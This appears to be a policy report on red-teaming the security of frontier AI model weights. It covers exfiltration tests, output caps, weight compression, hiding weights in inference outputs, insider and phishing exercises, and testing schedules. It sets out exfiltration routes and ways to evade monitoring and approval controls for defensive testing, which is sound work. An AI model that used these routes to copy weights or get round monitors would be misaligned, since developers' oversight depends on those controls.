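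Written permission should specify which systems the testers may touch and whether they may enter buildings or deceive staff. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo argues for allowing testers to do as much as is ethical. If the permission is too narrow, a system can look safe merely because the testers weren't allowed to try the easiest route.

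An openly available model of similar size is a better stand-in for the real weights than a file of repeated text. It has the same kind of contents as the real file, and anyone can already download it. Repeated text would compress to almost nothing, and software that looks for weight files might ignore it. The developer should store the stand-in beside the real weights under the same permissions. The testers can then show that they had access to that location by reading a short marker, without opening the real file.

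The data should go to a machine that the developer controls. The testers should stop if they disrupt a service that customers use, find signs of a real intruder, or discover a flaw too serious to leave open until the exercise ends.

A small group inside the company needs to know about the test, including someone with the authority to end it. The security team should not know, because catching intruders they were expecting proves little. The small group can check each alarm against the testers' log. Without that check, staff might shut down a data centre over an exercise or, once rumours spread, dismiss a real attack as part of the test.

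Afterwards, the developer compares the testers' log with its own records to find when an alarm first went off and when somebody acted on it. At SL4, RAND wants the hardware to prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs. Testers who control the weight server can check this by trying to alter the record of their actions.

The developer then repairs the flaws, and the testers retry the same routes and similar ones. The testers also have to remove their own tools. CISA's red team took over one organisation's network, starting with a program left over from an earlier assessment.

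### Software that keeps trying to get out

One of RAND's SL4 tests is automated. The developer places software inside the protected environment that holds the weights, and the software tries to copy itself and to contact a designated computer on the internet. If that computer receives a message, the environment has a leak. RAND reports that some people call this "blue-dye testing", presumably after the dye that plumbers use to trace leaks.

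The message needs only a serial number and a time to identify the machine that got through, so nothing sensitive has to leave. Because the software keeps trying, it can also catch new mistakes, such as a firewall rule that an engineer relaxed for a repair and forgot to restore.

If no message arrives, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may be sealed or the software may have crashed. To distinguish the two, the developer can have each copy regularly confirm to an internal machine that it is running. The developer can also open a controlled exit in a separate test network to check that the software can find it.

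Software that copies itself is a hazard in the most sensitive part of a network. It should have an expiry date, a limit on the number of copies and no permission to read the weights.

The test also leaves a large gap, because blue-dye software can find outside connections that shouldn't exist but doesn't show whether a thief could misuse the approved ones. An SL4 environment still has approved connections, for example to deliver the model's answers to customers.

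### Starting at the weight server

RAND's other SL4 test is manual. A team starts on the server or in the secure environment that stores the weights, searches for creative ways to get information out, and addresses the routes it finds.

Giving testers access to the developer's systems at the start saves a lot of effort. If a team has six weeks and needs five to break in, it has only one week left to look for a way to get the weights out. With access on the first day, it has all six. Starting inside also lets the team test an output limit separately from the defenses against break-ins.

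Nevo suggests further head starts for testers who can't match a state's resources. The developer might explain how its security system works, which saves the testers months of investigation. It might also give them three "cards", each of which lets them declare one difficult system defeated. A state might defeat such a system by using an unreported software flaw.

Nevo argues that if the team succeeds with this help, the developer can't object that a real attacker would have lacked it, because the help stands in for a stronger attacker's abilities. This is right as long as the developer chose the help with a particular attacker in mind. Three cards may be realistic for a leading intelligence agency but not for a lone criminal.

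A test that starts at the weight server can't show whether staff would have noticed the intruder stealing a password or moving between machines to get there. A real thief usually has to get through those stages without raising an alarm, so the test may understate the chance of catching a real thief. An exercise that starts with an ordinary employee's access would cover more of the route.

### How much a data cap lets out

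Searching can never prove that testers have found every route out of a data centre. A cap on total outgoing data is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing the routes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

RAND's SL3 benchmark gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour to authorised researchers. At that rate, about 3.5 GB can leave the server in a year, or 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model.

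However, a thief may not need the full terabyte. A compressed copy can perform well, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. For a 1 TB model that is 100 GB, of which the 400 KB cap lets out 3.5 percent a year.

A tenfold discount for compression may be too small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 if they were willing to spend effort on restoring it afterwards. The 16-fold reduction was achieved on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, which lost little accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. The evidence for larger models is less direct, so a hundredfold discount is better treated as a cautious planning assumption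 than as a measured result for frontier models.

The table applies these discounts to a 1 TB model. The last column assumes that data leaves at a steady rate.

| Limit | Output in a year | Share of the full 1 TB | Share of an effective 100 GB | Time to move 10 GB (hundredfold discount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% | About 3 years |
| 5 percent of 1 TB a year, over all connections (SL4) | 50 GB | 5% | 50% | About 10 weeks |
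| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 600% | About 6 days |

The SL4 cap covers more than the 400 KB limit in SL3, although it looks looser. It applies to every continuous connection out of the protected environment, and hardware has to enforce it. The SL3 limit covers only some of the ways to use the weights. RAND offers 5 percent as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. Calculated from the effective size, the cap would be 5 GB a year instead of 50 GB, so testers should ask which size the developer used before judging whether the cap is tight enough.

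They should also ask how many environments have their own cap. RAND allows a developer to keep copies of the weights in several protected environments, and its wording suggests that the cap applies to each one separately. If ten environments each released up to 5 percent of the model a year, an attacker who had broken into all ten could take a different part from each and have half the model within a year.

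The 50 accounts raise the same problem within a single site, since together they can move six times the effective size of the model in a year. A monthly quota also does little to limit speed. If all 50 accounts used their full allowance on the last day of one month and again on the first day of the next, 100 GB would leave in two days. To check for this, the developer can give testers several accounts and see whether their combined transfers trigger any response. RAND's SL3 monitoring is supposed to detect unusual activity across all users as well as by each user.

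Developers are likely to grant exceptions to a cap that obstructs ordinary work, so testers should observe researchers using the system under it. Nevo thinks people can't meaningfully process more than about 100 bits a second, and 400 KB an hour is nearly nine times that. He suggests sending researchers the numbers behind a chart and drawing the chart on their own computers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text usually compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress its model's answers and set a tighter cap without sending customers less text.

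No practical cap on data transfer protects very small secrets. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave the building with it.

### Theft through ordinary answers

Busy model servers often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so the strictest caps may be impractical for them. An attacker who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to customers. Blue-dye software wouldn't detect this, because the developer has approved the connection.

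*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a check for this kind of theft. A separate, trusted server recalculates how likely the model was to produce each part of an answer, and flags answers that differ too much from what the model would normally write. On an open model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. By the paper's estimate, stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

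The 200-day estimate is for the full terabyte. RAND's tenfold discount reduces it to 20 days, and a hundredfold discount reduces it to two. The check still slows the thief by the same factor, but the security team may have days rather than months to respond.

A developer can test the check safely on a separate copy of the service that runs an openly available model and has no customers. The testers control the answering server and try to include stand-in data in its replies. The developer measures how much gets through before the trusted server raises an alarm. The trusted server needs a separate test because an attacker who controlled both servers could switch off the check.

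### Buildings and decoys

Network limits don't stop a thief who can carry out a hard drive. RAND's physical security measures suggest what its tests of buildings could examine. At SL3, every path from a public area to the servers should have at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. At SL4, even two people acting together should not be able to reach the weights without further approval. Two testers with valid badges could try to reach them without it.

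Testers could also carry an inert storage device past the checkpoint, or leave one in the server room and time how long it stays there. RAND suggests monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3, so a device could stay there for a month even if the sweeps miss nothing. The testers shouldn't connect anything to working equipment, and they need a signed letter and a contact who will answer the phone if guards detain them. RAND's SL5 sites have armed guards, so an unannounced break-in there could get someone killed. A rehearsal the guards know about would be less realistic but far safer.

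Decoy weights are meant to catch a thief who is already inside the network. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, and setting an alert for when anyone opens it. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, any access is suspicious. Most employees shouldn't know which decoys exist.

RAND reports that many experts believe decoys are ineffective, but doesn't explain why. Two plausible reasons are that a careful attacker would be wary of such an easy target and that an insider may already know where the real weights are. But decoys are cheap, and a single mistake by an attacker is enough to reveal the intrusion. Anthropic listed decoy systems among its monitoring measures in 2025 but didn't report whether they had caught anyone.

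Red-team exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. The testers would have to be unaware of the decoys and start well away from the weights, since a team that starts at the real weight server has no reason to look for a fake. The developer could record how often testers opened a decoy and whether the security team acted on the alert. The developer would learn little from one team's failure to open a decoy, but results from ten exercises would be informative.

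### What counts as a pass

A developer passes an exfiltration test if no stand-in data gets out, or if the defenders detect the attempt in time to stop it. Brown and colleagues use a similar rule in their model of theft, where an attack fails if someone detects it before all the weights have left. But an alert that nobody reads shouldn't count as detection, because it doesn't stop the data from leaving.

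Before the test, the developer should decide how much data must leave for the result to count as a failure. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but RAND's warning about a quarter of the weights suggests a stricter limit. RAND also doubts that as little as 1 percent of a model is useful. For a 1 TB model, 1 percent is 10 GB, which is also the size of the whole model if it were shrunk a hundredfold. A failure threshold of 1 GB would leave a reasonable margin.

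How long defenders have to stop a theft depends on how fast the data leaves. If the theft takes minutes, only an automatic block can stop it. If it takes days or weeks, staff have a chance to investigate. A model stolen over several years may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. Testers should try more than one speed, because an alarm that detects a fast transfer may miss a slow one.

Testers can't spend years simulating a slow theft, but they can send stand-in data at the maximum permitted rate for four weeks. Under the 400 KB limit, that would move about 270 MB. The developer would learn whether the limit holds and whether anyone questions an account that constantly sends the maximum.

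Detecting a red team is good evidence of security only if the team tried to avoid detection. 80,000 Hours quotes Nevo describing companies that admit their red teams always get in but say the intrusions are always detected. If the testers were judged only on getting in, they had little reason to hide. Nevo recommends tying part of testers' pay to success. In an exfiltration test, success should include staying undetected.

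Brown and colleagues also show how the chance of detection depends on how long the theft takes. If the defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, a 30-day theft goes unnoticed 74 percent of the time, but a year-long theft goes unnoticed less than 3 percent of the time. A test can help estimate *p*. If testers send data out for 60 days and nobody notices, the daily chance is probably below 5 percent, because defenders with a higher daily chance would have missed the transfer less than one time in 20.

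The formula assumes that the defenders get a new chance to detect the theft every day. If no alarm covers the route, they are as likely to miss the theft on day 300 as on day one, and a lower cap only delays the loss. After a failed test, the developer therefore needs to find out whether an alarm existed but was too slow, which a lower cap might fix, or whether no alarm covered the route.

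## How can insiders be simulated?

A developer can simulate an insider by giving outside testers an employee's login, recruiting a real employee to play a disloyal one, staging improper requests to see whether staff refuse and report them, or sending staff fake phishing messages. All four methods are better for testing permissions, approvals and alarms than for predicting who might betray the company, because no participant has a real insider's reasons for stealing.

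### Four kinds of exercise

| Exercise | Controls it tests | Controls it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers use an employee's credentials | Access limits, monitoring, and whether software enforces two-person approval | Hiring checks; whether colleagues notice a change in someone they know |
| A real employee plays a disloyal one | The same controls, plus the judgement of approvers and the alertness of colleagues | Hiring checks, which this employee passed honestly |
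| Staged offers or improper requests | Whether staff refuse and report, including staff who approve access | Access limits and the monitoring of computer systems |
| Phishing drills | Whether outsiders can trick staff into letting them in; reporting of suspicious messages | Defences against an employee who means to steal |

RAND includes the credentials test at SL3, the lowest level meant to stop insiders. The outside team can also ask for any access or information that would help it test another part of the system. But a login doesn't give the team an employee's knowledge, such as which old project folder still holds a checkpoint or which manager approves requests without reading them.

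A recruited employee may know both, and so makes a more realistic thief. The result depends heavily on whom the developer recruits. An engineer who helped build the storage system will probably get much further than someone who joined last month, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise with people in different jobs.

None of the four exercises tests hiring checks. To do that, a tester would have to apply for a job with an invented work history and see whether the background check exposed it. RAND's SL3 list also calls for staff who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems to be screened extensively every six months. A developer could test this by giving a volunteer an undeclared outside job that exists only on paper and seeing whether the next screening finds it.

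### How an engineer copied Google's files

One of the best-documented insider thefts at an AI company involved undeclared outside work. According to the Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

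Tom's Hardware's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing GPU and TPU trade secrets* reports that Ding copied data from source files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This helped him avoid detection, perhaps because Google monitored the original files more closely than new ones with the same contents.

There were other warning signs. Prosecutors said that Ding hid from Google his roles at two Chinese technology companies, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting one of the companies, an intern used his ID card to make it seem that he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google passed information to the FBI within days, The Wire China reports, and officers searched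 his home on 6 January 2024, more than a year and a half after the first upload.

The trial judge described former Google engineer Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A simulated insider therefore doesn't need to be brilliant to be realistic. A volunteer could repeat Ding's steps with harmless documents, or lend someone their badge and log in from another city to see whether anybody compares the badge and login records.

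An earlier case also involved a departing Google employee. The Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced to 18 Months in Jail* describes how Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected internal server. Prosecutors said he took a trade secret "on his way out the door". Two cases don't show how common this is, but they are a good reason to test what happens when someone is about to leave. For example, a volunteer could hand in a pretend resignation, start downloading files the next day, and see whether the security team has begun to watch the account more closely.

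Both men took documents, which are probably too small for a cap on outgoing data to stop, and Ding's method would be far too slow for stealing a model. The cases are therefore more useful for designing tests of monitoring and reporting than tests of such caps. They also involve only insiders who were caught, and more careful insiders may behave differently.

### One researcher and a decoy

Suppose a developer recruits a researcher who works on model training but has no standing access to stored weights. Her task in the exercise is to obtain a copy of decoy weights, a fake model file. The developer protects the decoy as carefully as the real weights instead of leaving it exposed as bait.

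She spends the first week working alone. She tries to open the file, and the attempt should fail and set off an alert. She then requests temporary access, with a plausible but false reason, from an approver who doesn't know about the exercise. If the approver agrees without asking any questions, the second approval adds little protection.

She also looks for ways to avoid needing approval. RAND warns of three ways around two-person approval for changes to sensitive code: a feature that forces a change through, direct file access that bypasses the standard tools, and existing flaws in the system. Finally, she asks a few colleagues for small favours that break the rules, such as leaving a session logged in over lunch.

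In the second week, a colleague with approval rights joins her. Two-person approval can't stop two conspirators, so the developer learns nothing new when they get past it, but it can learn from testing the other controls they face. At SL3, RAND calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. At SL4, it suggests delaying changes to the code that controls access to the weights by at least 24 hours, so that other staff can see and block them. The pair could propose such a change on a Friday evening to test whether anyone reads it before it can take effect on Saturday evening.

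Their chances also depend on who chooses the approver. Suppose 20 people can approve a request and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to collude. If the researcher could sound out all 20 without anyone reporting her, she would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one partner. If software picks the approver at random, her chance is 5 percent.

The developer should record several results for each stage:

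| Measure | Researcher alone | With a colluding approver |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | How much of the decoy she could read or copy, and by which route | Whether the pair obtained a complete copy |
| Time to alert | From her first forbidden action to the first alert | From the improper approval to the first alert |
| Response | Whether someone investigated and cut off her access | Whether they also checked the approver's account |
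| Colleagues' reports | How many of the people she asked for favours reported her | Whether anyone outside the pair questioned the approval |

Separate measures help the developer choose a remedy. If an alert goes off after ten minutes and nobody opens it for nine days, a more sensitive alarm would waste money. If three colleagues notice something odd and each assumes someone else will report it, the problem is probably the training or the reporting channel.

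This researcher can request temporary access to the weights. Anthropic's published security goal does not cover insiders who can request such access, so a developer with the same goal could fail the exercise and still claim to have met its goal.

### Will staff refuse and report?

In a staged approach, the testers target people's judgement. For example, a tester might pose as a consultant and offer an engineer $500 for a phone call about how the company stores checkpoints. A manager who is in on the exercise might also ask an administrator to skip the second approval "just this once". The developer records whether the person refuses, whether they report the request, and what happens to the report. Reporting matters because a thief who is refused can ask somebody else.

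At SL3, RAND would prefer the security team to stage attacks on staff to check whether they report them. At SL4 it adds occasional employee integrity testing, but accepts that the "predictive reliability of different integrity testing approaches is unclear". It says that at least some forms of testing deter misconduct. An employee who suspects that an offer is a test may refuse it for that reason alone. This deterrence is useful, but it makes the test result less informative, because the same employee might accept an offer that seemed genuine.

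The European Commission's Code of Practice (Appendix 4.5, point 4) calls for periodic personnel integrity testing to validate a company's defences against insiders, but it doesn't define the term or say how many staff to test. An honesty questionnaire, like those some employers give job applicants, would be a poor substitute for a staged request because it measures what people say about themselves and doesn't test the reporting channel. Without a definition, though, a company might argue that a questionnaire is enough.

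Even a good integrity test can validate only some of the insider defences in the Code. It could show whether training has taught staff to recognise and report an approach, but not whether a company has limited the number of people with direct access to the weights or would spot tampering with training data. It also doesn't cover AI models, which the Code counts as potential insiders too.

Small tests can also be misleading. Suppose five employees receive an improper request and all five report it. If only 55 percent of staff would report such a request, this result would still occur about one time in 20. Twenty reports out of 20 would be much stronger evidence, since the true rate would probably be above 86 percent. But after 20 approaches, staff may well be talking about the tests.

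Reporting can also expose only some insiders. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. On these figures, even if people had reported everything they noticed, they would have exposed fewer than half of the thieves. The share could be lower for thieves who were never caught, as they may have given colleagues less to notice.

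For people with direct access to weights, RAND recommends a scheme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses to assess people who work with nuclear weapons. The scheme would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. Continuing assessment is better suited than a single staged offer to detecting a gradual change of loyalty. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so even a perfect background check when he was hired might have found nothing.

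### What phishing drills measure

A phishing drill tests whether an outsider could trick an employee into giving them access, usually by counting how many people click on a link in a fake message. RAND intends its SL2 drills to find and educate staff who don't follow security policy.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that phishing training does very little. They analysed eight months of phishing drills at UC San Diego Health, which randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a fake link saw one of four kinds of training page. The fifth group saw only an error message. On average, the failure rate of the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the fifth group. Staff who had recently completed their annual security course did no better than those who had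 taken it long before.

More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24 percent of users formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message, but Ho and colleagues caution that more careful people may be more likely to finish. They also cite an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, which found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm.

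The message affected the click rate far more than the training did. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 percent for one about holiday policy. A developer could therefore report an excellent result by sending a message that is easy to spot as fake, and an outsider can't interpret a click rate without knowing what the message said. The share of staff who had clicked on a link at least once rose from about 10 percent after the first month to 56 percent by the end.

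An attacker needs only one person to click. If ten employees receive a message that fools 30 percent of people, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 97 percent. Lowering the individual rate by 1.7 percentage points reduces that chance to 96 percent. Hospital staff may differ from AI researchers, but the researchers would have to be far better at spotting fakes to change the conclusion. It is safer to assume someone will click, and to test whether the attacker can get from that person's laptop to the weights.

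The drills did not test whether email filters would stop the fake messages, because the hospital configured its email system to let them through. The data covered clicks and training but not whether anyone reported the messages. A developer would want to know both, and the time to the first report may matter more than the click rate, because one quick report lets the security team delete the message from everyone else's inbox.

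### Consent, trust and whistleblowing

Using an outside team with a borrowed login involves deceiving hardly anyone. Recruiting an employee to play the insider involves deceiving colleagues, and staging a bribe involves deceiving its target about something that could end a career. Exercises that test human judgement are therefore harder on staff, and it seems sensible to use staged approaches to employees sparingly.

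The safeguards in UC San Diego Health's drills are a reasonable starting point. Employees knew that the organisation ran simulations, but not when. It assured them that the results would not affect their employment, and the outside researchers received only anonymised data. The security, legal and research compliance teams all approved the work. Ho and colleagues note that other studies have found that drills can cause stress and fatigue, although employees in some interviews viewed them favourably.

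These safeguards are harder to apply to bribery. A developer that promises not to act on the result may have to keep employing an administrator who agreed to sell access to the weights. Without that promise, it may lose staff for accepting an offer that no real criminal would have made them. The developer could avoid this dilemma by testing for ordinary lapses, such as agreeing to skip an approval, and leaving out large bribes. It could then promise to report results only for whole teams, and to respond to a poor result by improving its procedures.

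An employee who volunteers to play the insider needs written permission, as any tester does, and should also be promised that the exercise will not affect their personnel record. Colleagues may feel betrayed when they learn that it was an exercise, and promptly explaining it to everyone involved would help.

Employment law limits what a developer can do, and the limits vary by country. In Germany, for example, an elected works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees. A developer with offices in several countries may therefore need different exercises in each, or a single design that satisfies the strictest rules.

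To protect whistleblowing, testers should never pose as journalists or regulators. Suppose a tester posing as a journalist asks a researcher for documents about a safety problem. A researcher who agreed would fail the test, even though the law might protect a similar disclosure in real life. Staff who heard about the test would also hesitate to contact a real journalist or regulator. For the same reason, the developer shouldn't search the exercise records for people who have contacted a journalist or regulator.

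The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter already considered legal protection for whistleblowers too limited. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated whistleblower channel with the option of anonymity.

Some improper requests also come from senior managers, whom the EU Code counts among potential insiders. At SL4, RAND calls for staff to know how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official. A developer could test this by having a willing executive ask an administrator for a copy of the decoy weights. If the only reporting form goes to that executive's own department, the exercise has found a serious flaw, even if the administrator did nothing wrong.

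### Motive and coercion

Motive is difficult to establish even after a theft. A jury found Ding guilty of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August 2026 the judge threw out those seven counts for lack of such evidence but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A security team is unlikely to work out an engineer's intent from access logs when an 11-day trial couldn't settle it.

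Many controls don't depend on the insider's motive. A missing permission blocks a greedy employee and an idealistic one alike, and an output limit slows both equally. A volunteer who only pretends to steal can therefore test these controls fairly.

An exercise with volunteers can't show whether deterrence works. RAND advises developers to warn staff that the company will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, but a volunteer with written permission has no reason to fear prosecution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was sentenced to 12 months minus one day, when the standard range was zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network. Someone who expected to build a valuable company from stolen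 technology might accept the risk of such penalties.

A volunteer playing an insider lacks the debts, grudges or secret meetings that might alert colleagues to a real one. The developer can imitate some outward signs, such as an undeclared job, but a volunteer who acts nervous on instruction may be easier or harder to spot than someone with a real secret.

Coercion is harder still to simulate, because no responsible tester would threaten an employee's family. RAND deals with it at SL5 through protection rather than testing, giving senior officials and people with access to sensitive material physical security and counterintelligence support, which should make them harder to threaten or extort. The second week of the decoy exercise can still test part of the problem, because an approver acting under threat takes the same actions in the computer system as one who has joined the plot.

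A developer could also give approvers a duress code, a PIN that appears to work normally but silently alerts the security team. A volunteer could enter it as a test, which would show how quickly help arrives but not whether a frightened person would dare to use it.

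## Should testing be continuous or periodic?

A developer needs both continuous and periodic testing, because they find different flaws. Automated checks can catch a wrong setting within days, but only if somebody has programmed them to recognise that kind of mistake. An outside exercise can reveal flaws that nobody anticipated, but a flaw that appears a week after the exercise ends may last until the next one, a year or more later.

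### From daily checks to months of attack

An automated check runs without a person starting it. Every night, software might compare each firewall's settings with the approved version, try to log in with the accounts of people who have left, and try to send out more harmless data than the output cap allows. Blue-dye software, which keeps trying to contact the outside world, is another example. Each run costs very little, but the check does the same thing every time.

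A standing internal team is a group of employees who attack the company all year. They already know the systems, so they can test a new cluster in its first week and retry an attack the day after engineers repair the flaw. But they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the defences.

An outside exercise is slower and broader. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers threat-led tests of financial firms, describes about four weeks of gathering intelligence on likely attackers, followed by at least 12 weeks of active attack. The testers need this time to work through every stage of an attack and reach the agreed targets. If they get stuck, the small group that manages the test can give them the information or access they need to try the next stage.

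None of these tests is designed to find an intruder who is already in the system. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, recommended that FedRAMP pair penetration tests with threat hunting, in which analysts search a system for signs of intruders without waiting for an alert. For example, if testers find an open route to the weights in June and records show that it appeared in March, analysts should search the logs from those three months for anyone who used it.

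### Configuration drift

Configuration drift occurs when a system's actual settings gradually diverge from the ones its owner approved. Each step may be reasonable. For example, an engineer opens a connection to fix a stalled training run, a researcher receives temporary access that nobody revokes, and a new cluster inherits both changes because somebody copied the old cluster's settings. By July, an auditor who approved the original cluster in January would have an inaccurate understanding of how either cluster is configured.

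Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" because AI systems change constantly. They mean changes to models, the surrounding software and user behaviour, and mention configuration drift only as an example. But their argument applies to infrastructure too, since developers keep adding computing sites, moving checkpoints between them and giving new AI agents access to internal systems.

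One proposal is to match the frequency of each assessment to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and incident response once or twice a year, and would review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Software would monitor configuration continuously and raise an alert when a system departed from the settings the auditor had certified.

Brundage and colleagues also place "security posture" among the things that change slowly. This is reasonable for a developer's policies and staffing, but a firewall rule can change in a minute. For the security of model weights, it makes more sense to review yearly who may approve an outside connection and to check daily which connections exist.

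They also propose certificates that stay valid only while stated conditions hold. An attestation that a cluster passed an exfiltration test could lapse when the developer adds a route out of the cluster. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. If every edit to a firewall suspended the certificate, it would hardly ever be valid. A narrower rule might suspend it only when a change adds a route out of the protected environment, a copy of the weights, or a new group of people or programs with access.

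### How long does a flaw last?

A simple formula shows how the frequency and quality of tests combine. Suppose tests take place at regular intervals of length *T*, and each has a probability *d* of finding a given flaw. If the flaw arises at a random time, it exists for *T*/2 on average before the first test. Finding it takes 1/*d* tests on average, so a further 1/*d* − 1 intervals pass after the first test. The average time until someone finds the flaw is therefore:

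*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

The table applies the formula to some invented but plausible cases.

| Test | Interval | Chance of finding the flaw each time | Average time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside exercise | 3 years | 50% | 4.5 years |
| Outside exercise | 1 year | 50% | 18 months |
| Internal team | 3 months | 30% | 8.5 months |
| Automated check | 1 week | 10% | 9.5 weeks |
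| Automated check | 1 day | 90% | About 15 hours |
| Any test that can't see the flaw | Any | 0% | Never found |

A weak weekly check can therefore be far more effective than a strong yearly exercise, as long as it has some chance of detecting the flaw. If it has none, running it hourly instead of weekly does not help.

Some flaws last much longer than these averages. With a yearly exercise that finds half of all flaws, one flaw in eight survives three exercises in a row and so lasts more than three years. With the weekly check, 35 percent of flaws last longer than ten weeks, which is roughly how long a thief would need to copy a heavily compressed 1 TB model under RAND's example of an SL4 output limit.

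The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the flaw, which is often false. If a weekly check inspects a new random tenth of the developer's machines each time, it has a 10 percent chance of reaching the faulty machine each week, and the formula works. If it inspects the same tenth every week, it finds the flaw on the first check or never.

Human testers have a similar problem. A team might always find flaws in software and never find flaws in door locks. If half of the flaws are of each kind, the team finds 50 percent of them, and the formula predicts that flaws last 18 months on average with a yearly exercise. But the software flaws would last six months on average, and the lock flaws would last indefinitely. Hiring a different team each year would bring the real result closer to the formula, because another team may know about locks.

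The formula also assumes that a flaw stays until someone finds it, but some flaws are temporary. If an engineer opens a firewall for two days, a weekly check has a 29 percent chance of running while it is open. A log of every firewall change would catch this much more reliably than any schedule of tests.

### Which flaws suit which test?

Automated checks suit flaws that are common, quick to appear and easy to describe in advance, as most drift is. For example, software can recognise an account that should have expired, a missing update or a cluster without an output cap, and it can check every machine. A human tester would find this work tedious and soon start to skip some machines.

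An internal team is better at finding flaws that arise when systems change in ways nobody has written a check for. A new tool for moving checkpoints might be safe alone but let researchers avoid the second approval when combined with an older tool. A team member who understands both tools could find this within days of launch, whereas an outside exercise might not start for months.

The outside exercise is best kept for flaws in people, the overall design and the response to an attack. These tend to change more slowly, so a long interval between exercises does less harm. They are also the flaws the developer's own staff are most likely to overlook. For example, a nightly comparison of settings would not have revealed the failure to respond that CISA's red team exposed in 2022.

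The outside exercise can also improve the automated checks. If testers reach the weights through a forgotten account, engineers can write a check that looks for forgotten accounts every night. This raises the chance that the software finds the next one from zero to nearly 100 percent, a much larger gain than deleting the one account the testers used.

### FedRAMP's schedule

FedRAMP is moving from yearly events towards continuous checks. According to Schellman, a company that assesses services for the programme, the earlier rules required services at the moderate and high levels to undergo a red-team exercise every year in addition to a penetration test. But as of February 2024, FedRAMP had not yet published guidance on how to conduct the exercise (Schellman, 2024).

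New FedRAMP rules took effect in July 2026, with most of the changes for existing services becoming compulsory later. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme has replaced its low, moderate and high levels with four classes, A to D. It has also removed most of the values it used to set within the NIST baselines and expects providers to choose their own. The penetration-testing control in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* therefore leaves the frequency of testing to the provider.

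FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires an independent assessor to examine the penetration-testing control of Class B services under the older certification route at least once a year. The assessor can do this by checking that the provider kept to its own testing schedule, so the requirement doesn't necessarily mean a new test every year.

In FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), penetration testing is one technique within a continuous duty to find weaknesses, alongside scanning, bug bounties and automated tests of controls. The October 2026 version also links red-team exercises to this duty, but sets no interval for them. It does recommend how often providers should look for weaknesses in different parts of their systems:

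| Class | Parts likely to drift | Parts unlikely to drift | Samples of similar machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 6 months | 14 days |
| B | 1 month | 6 months | 7 days |
| C | 14 days | 1 month | 3 days |
| D | 7 days | 1 month | 1 day |

At these intervals, drift goes undetected for an average of three and a half days in Class D and about six and a half weeks in Class A, assuming each check catches any drift present. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027, but the intervals will remain recommendations (FedRAMP, 2026).

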